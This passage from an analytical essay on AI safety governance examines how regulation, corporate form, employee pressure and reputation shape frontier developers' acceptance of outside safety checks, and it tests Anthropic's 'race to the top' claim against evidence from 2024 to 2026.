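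With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing its own safety work. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, since the final product must be at least as safe as it was before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires under any split that gives both companies a share.

Rules that bind both companies can make both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns more than without regulation. The companies couldn't achieve this with a promise, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25. The rule works as a commitment device, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation.

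The American state laws avoid the arrangement that backfires because they place duties on the companies that train frontier models. A rule that required hospitals to check their AI tools but placed no duties on model developers would be closer to that arrangement.

In Tsoy's model of a provider that sells to competing businesses, a legal safety minimum for the businesses never backfires by reducing the provider's own safety work. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees on its share of the revenue before doing any safety work, so it can cut that work and keep the same share. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work before negotiating its fee. If it saved $4 million by doing less, and its customers then had to spend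 an extra $10 million to meet the legal minimum, they might negotiate $5 million off the fee, leaving the provider $1 million worse off.

But in Tsoy's model, requiring a minimum amount of safety work from the provider may achieve nothing. Suppose each business wants 100 units of safety work in total, and the provider supplies 40 of them. If a rule makes the provider supply 70, each business cuts its own work from 60 units to 30, and the total stays at 100. Only a minimum above 100 would make the final product safer.

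Both results are about the amount of safety work, not whether outsiders can check it, and both assume that regulators catch every violation. For the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out, a business might do no safety work of its own, so a minimum safety requirement for the provider would not displace any.

### Founders and corporate form

What founders say about the dangers of AI doesn't predict very well which companies accept outside checks. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its main purpose, which fits its high ranking. But Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could threaten humanity, and his company, xAI, has no outside tests on record. Mark Zuckerberg once called AI doomsday predictions irresponsible, yet Meta used eight outside firms.

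A company's legal form fits the pattern better, at least for the more demanding checks. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of its board. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Of the nine developers, only these two promised any outside audit in their frameworks, and they were the first two to promise embedded evaluators. Google DeepMind and Meta are part of ordinary listed companies.

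One plausible reason is that a board with duties beyond profit may want information that managers would rather not give it, and a committee of OpenAI's foundation will receive Transluce's complete findings. But there are only two cases, and other features they share could explain the pattern equally well. For example, AI is the whole business of both companies, so a disaster would damage them more than it would damage Alphabet or Meta.

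A company's legal form doesn't guarantee much either. xAI also began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC later reported that it had given up that status by May 2024. Anthropic's trust didn't prevent it from dropping its promise to pause. Directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion in balancing profit and purpose, and usually only shareholders can sue them over how they do so.

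### Employees and reputation

Skilled researchers are scarce, so they can pressure a developer by threatening to leave. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned and said safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later.

Suppose 30 researchers, each worth $1 million a year to an employer, prefer to work for a company that accepts outside checks. If two developers both accept checks or both refuse them, each employs 15 of the researchers. If only one accepts checks, it employs all 30. Accepting checks is therefore worth $15 million a year to each developer whatever its rival does, so both will accept them if they cost less than that. Each then has the same number of researchers as before but also pays for the checks. The two developers' choices are neither substitutes nor complements here, unlike in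 the case of buyers who would deal only with checked suppliers. Competition for staff could therefore lead several developers to adopt checks even if none saw another do so.

Employees don't always push for safety, though. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Their reasons may have included loyalty and the value of their shares, but they used their power against the board meant to put the company's mission ahead of profit.

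The law can also help outside checkers by protecting employees, who can reveal broken promises that an auditor would miss. Illinois bans retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. It also requires large developers to let these staff raise concerns anonymously and to update them monthly on the response. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that these protections go further than California's, and that New York's law has none.

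Reputation gives developers a reason to adopt verifiable safety commitments only if outsiders can recognise good practice. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good. Such investors might reward a company for announcing an evaluator without noticing how little the evaluator could see.

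The same paper argues that safety work inside a company is fragile, since managers can scale it back without outsiders noticing. It cites Meta, which disbanded its responsible AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated an ethics division. An outside check is harder to drop quietly, which may be why a manager who cares about safety would want one and a manager who expects priorities to change would not.

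### Is there a race to the top?

Anthropic claims that a cautious leader can start a "race to the top" in which its rivals improve their safety practices too. Rivals might copy the leader to win back customers or staff, or because it has shown that a practice is workable. The practice would then be a strategic complement, meaning that one company's adoption gives the others more reason to adopt it. The main objection is that the leader and its rivals face the same governments, so they might converge on similar practices without copying each other.

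The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when a leader adopts something that no government has required. A good test is the yearly outside review of its procedures that Anthropic added to its policy in October 2024. Twenty months later, none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had promised anything as broad. This counts against the race to the top and is what the objection would predict, since no law yet required such a review. Illinois will soon require something similar, so if rivals adopt it in 2027, the law will be the more likely reason.

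OpenAI's matching promise of embedded evaluators is better support for Anthropic's case because no law required it, though the intrusion at Hugging Face had put pressure on both companies. The retreat from promises to pause is harder to explain by regulatory pressure alone, since regulation was becoming stricter at the time and the promises should not have become weaker. But the retreat is hardly evidence of a race to the top either.

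A leading company might also influence its rivals through lawmakers. If Illinois's legislators modelled their audit requirement on Anthropic's review, both the law and Anthropic's example would explain why its rivals raised their standards, even though none of them chose to follow Anthropic. Drafting records and legislators' testimony could show where the idea for the audit came from.

A change in the law would provide a sharper test. If Congress cancelled Illinois's audit requirement before 2028, developers that had prepared only because of the law should stop, while those that were following Anthropic should continue for as long as Anthropic did. Imitation would also be a more likely explanation than legal pressure if Mistral or Z.ai fell below Illinois's thresholds, and so weren't covered by the law, but introduced yearly audits soon after their rivals did, unless their own governments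 had asked for them.

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence, because they could show whether managers were discussing a rival's announcement or a regulator's deadline when they decided. Companies rarely publish these documents, but California's suit against OpenAI could bring some into court.
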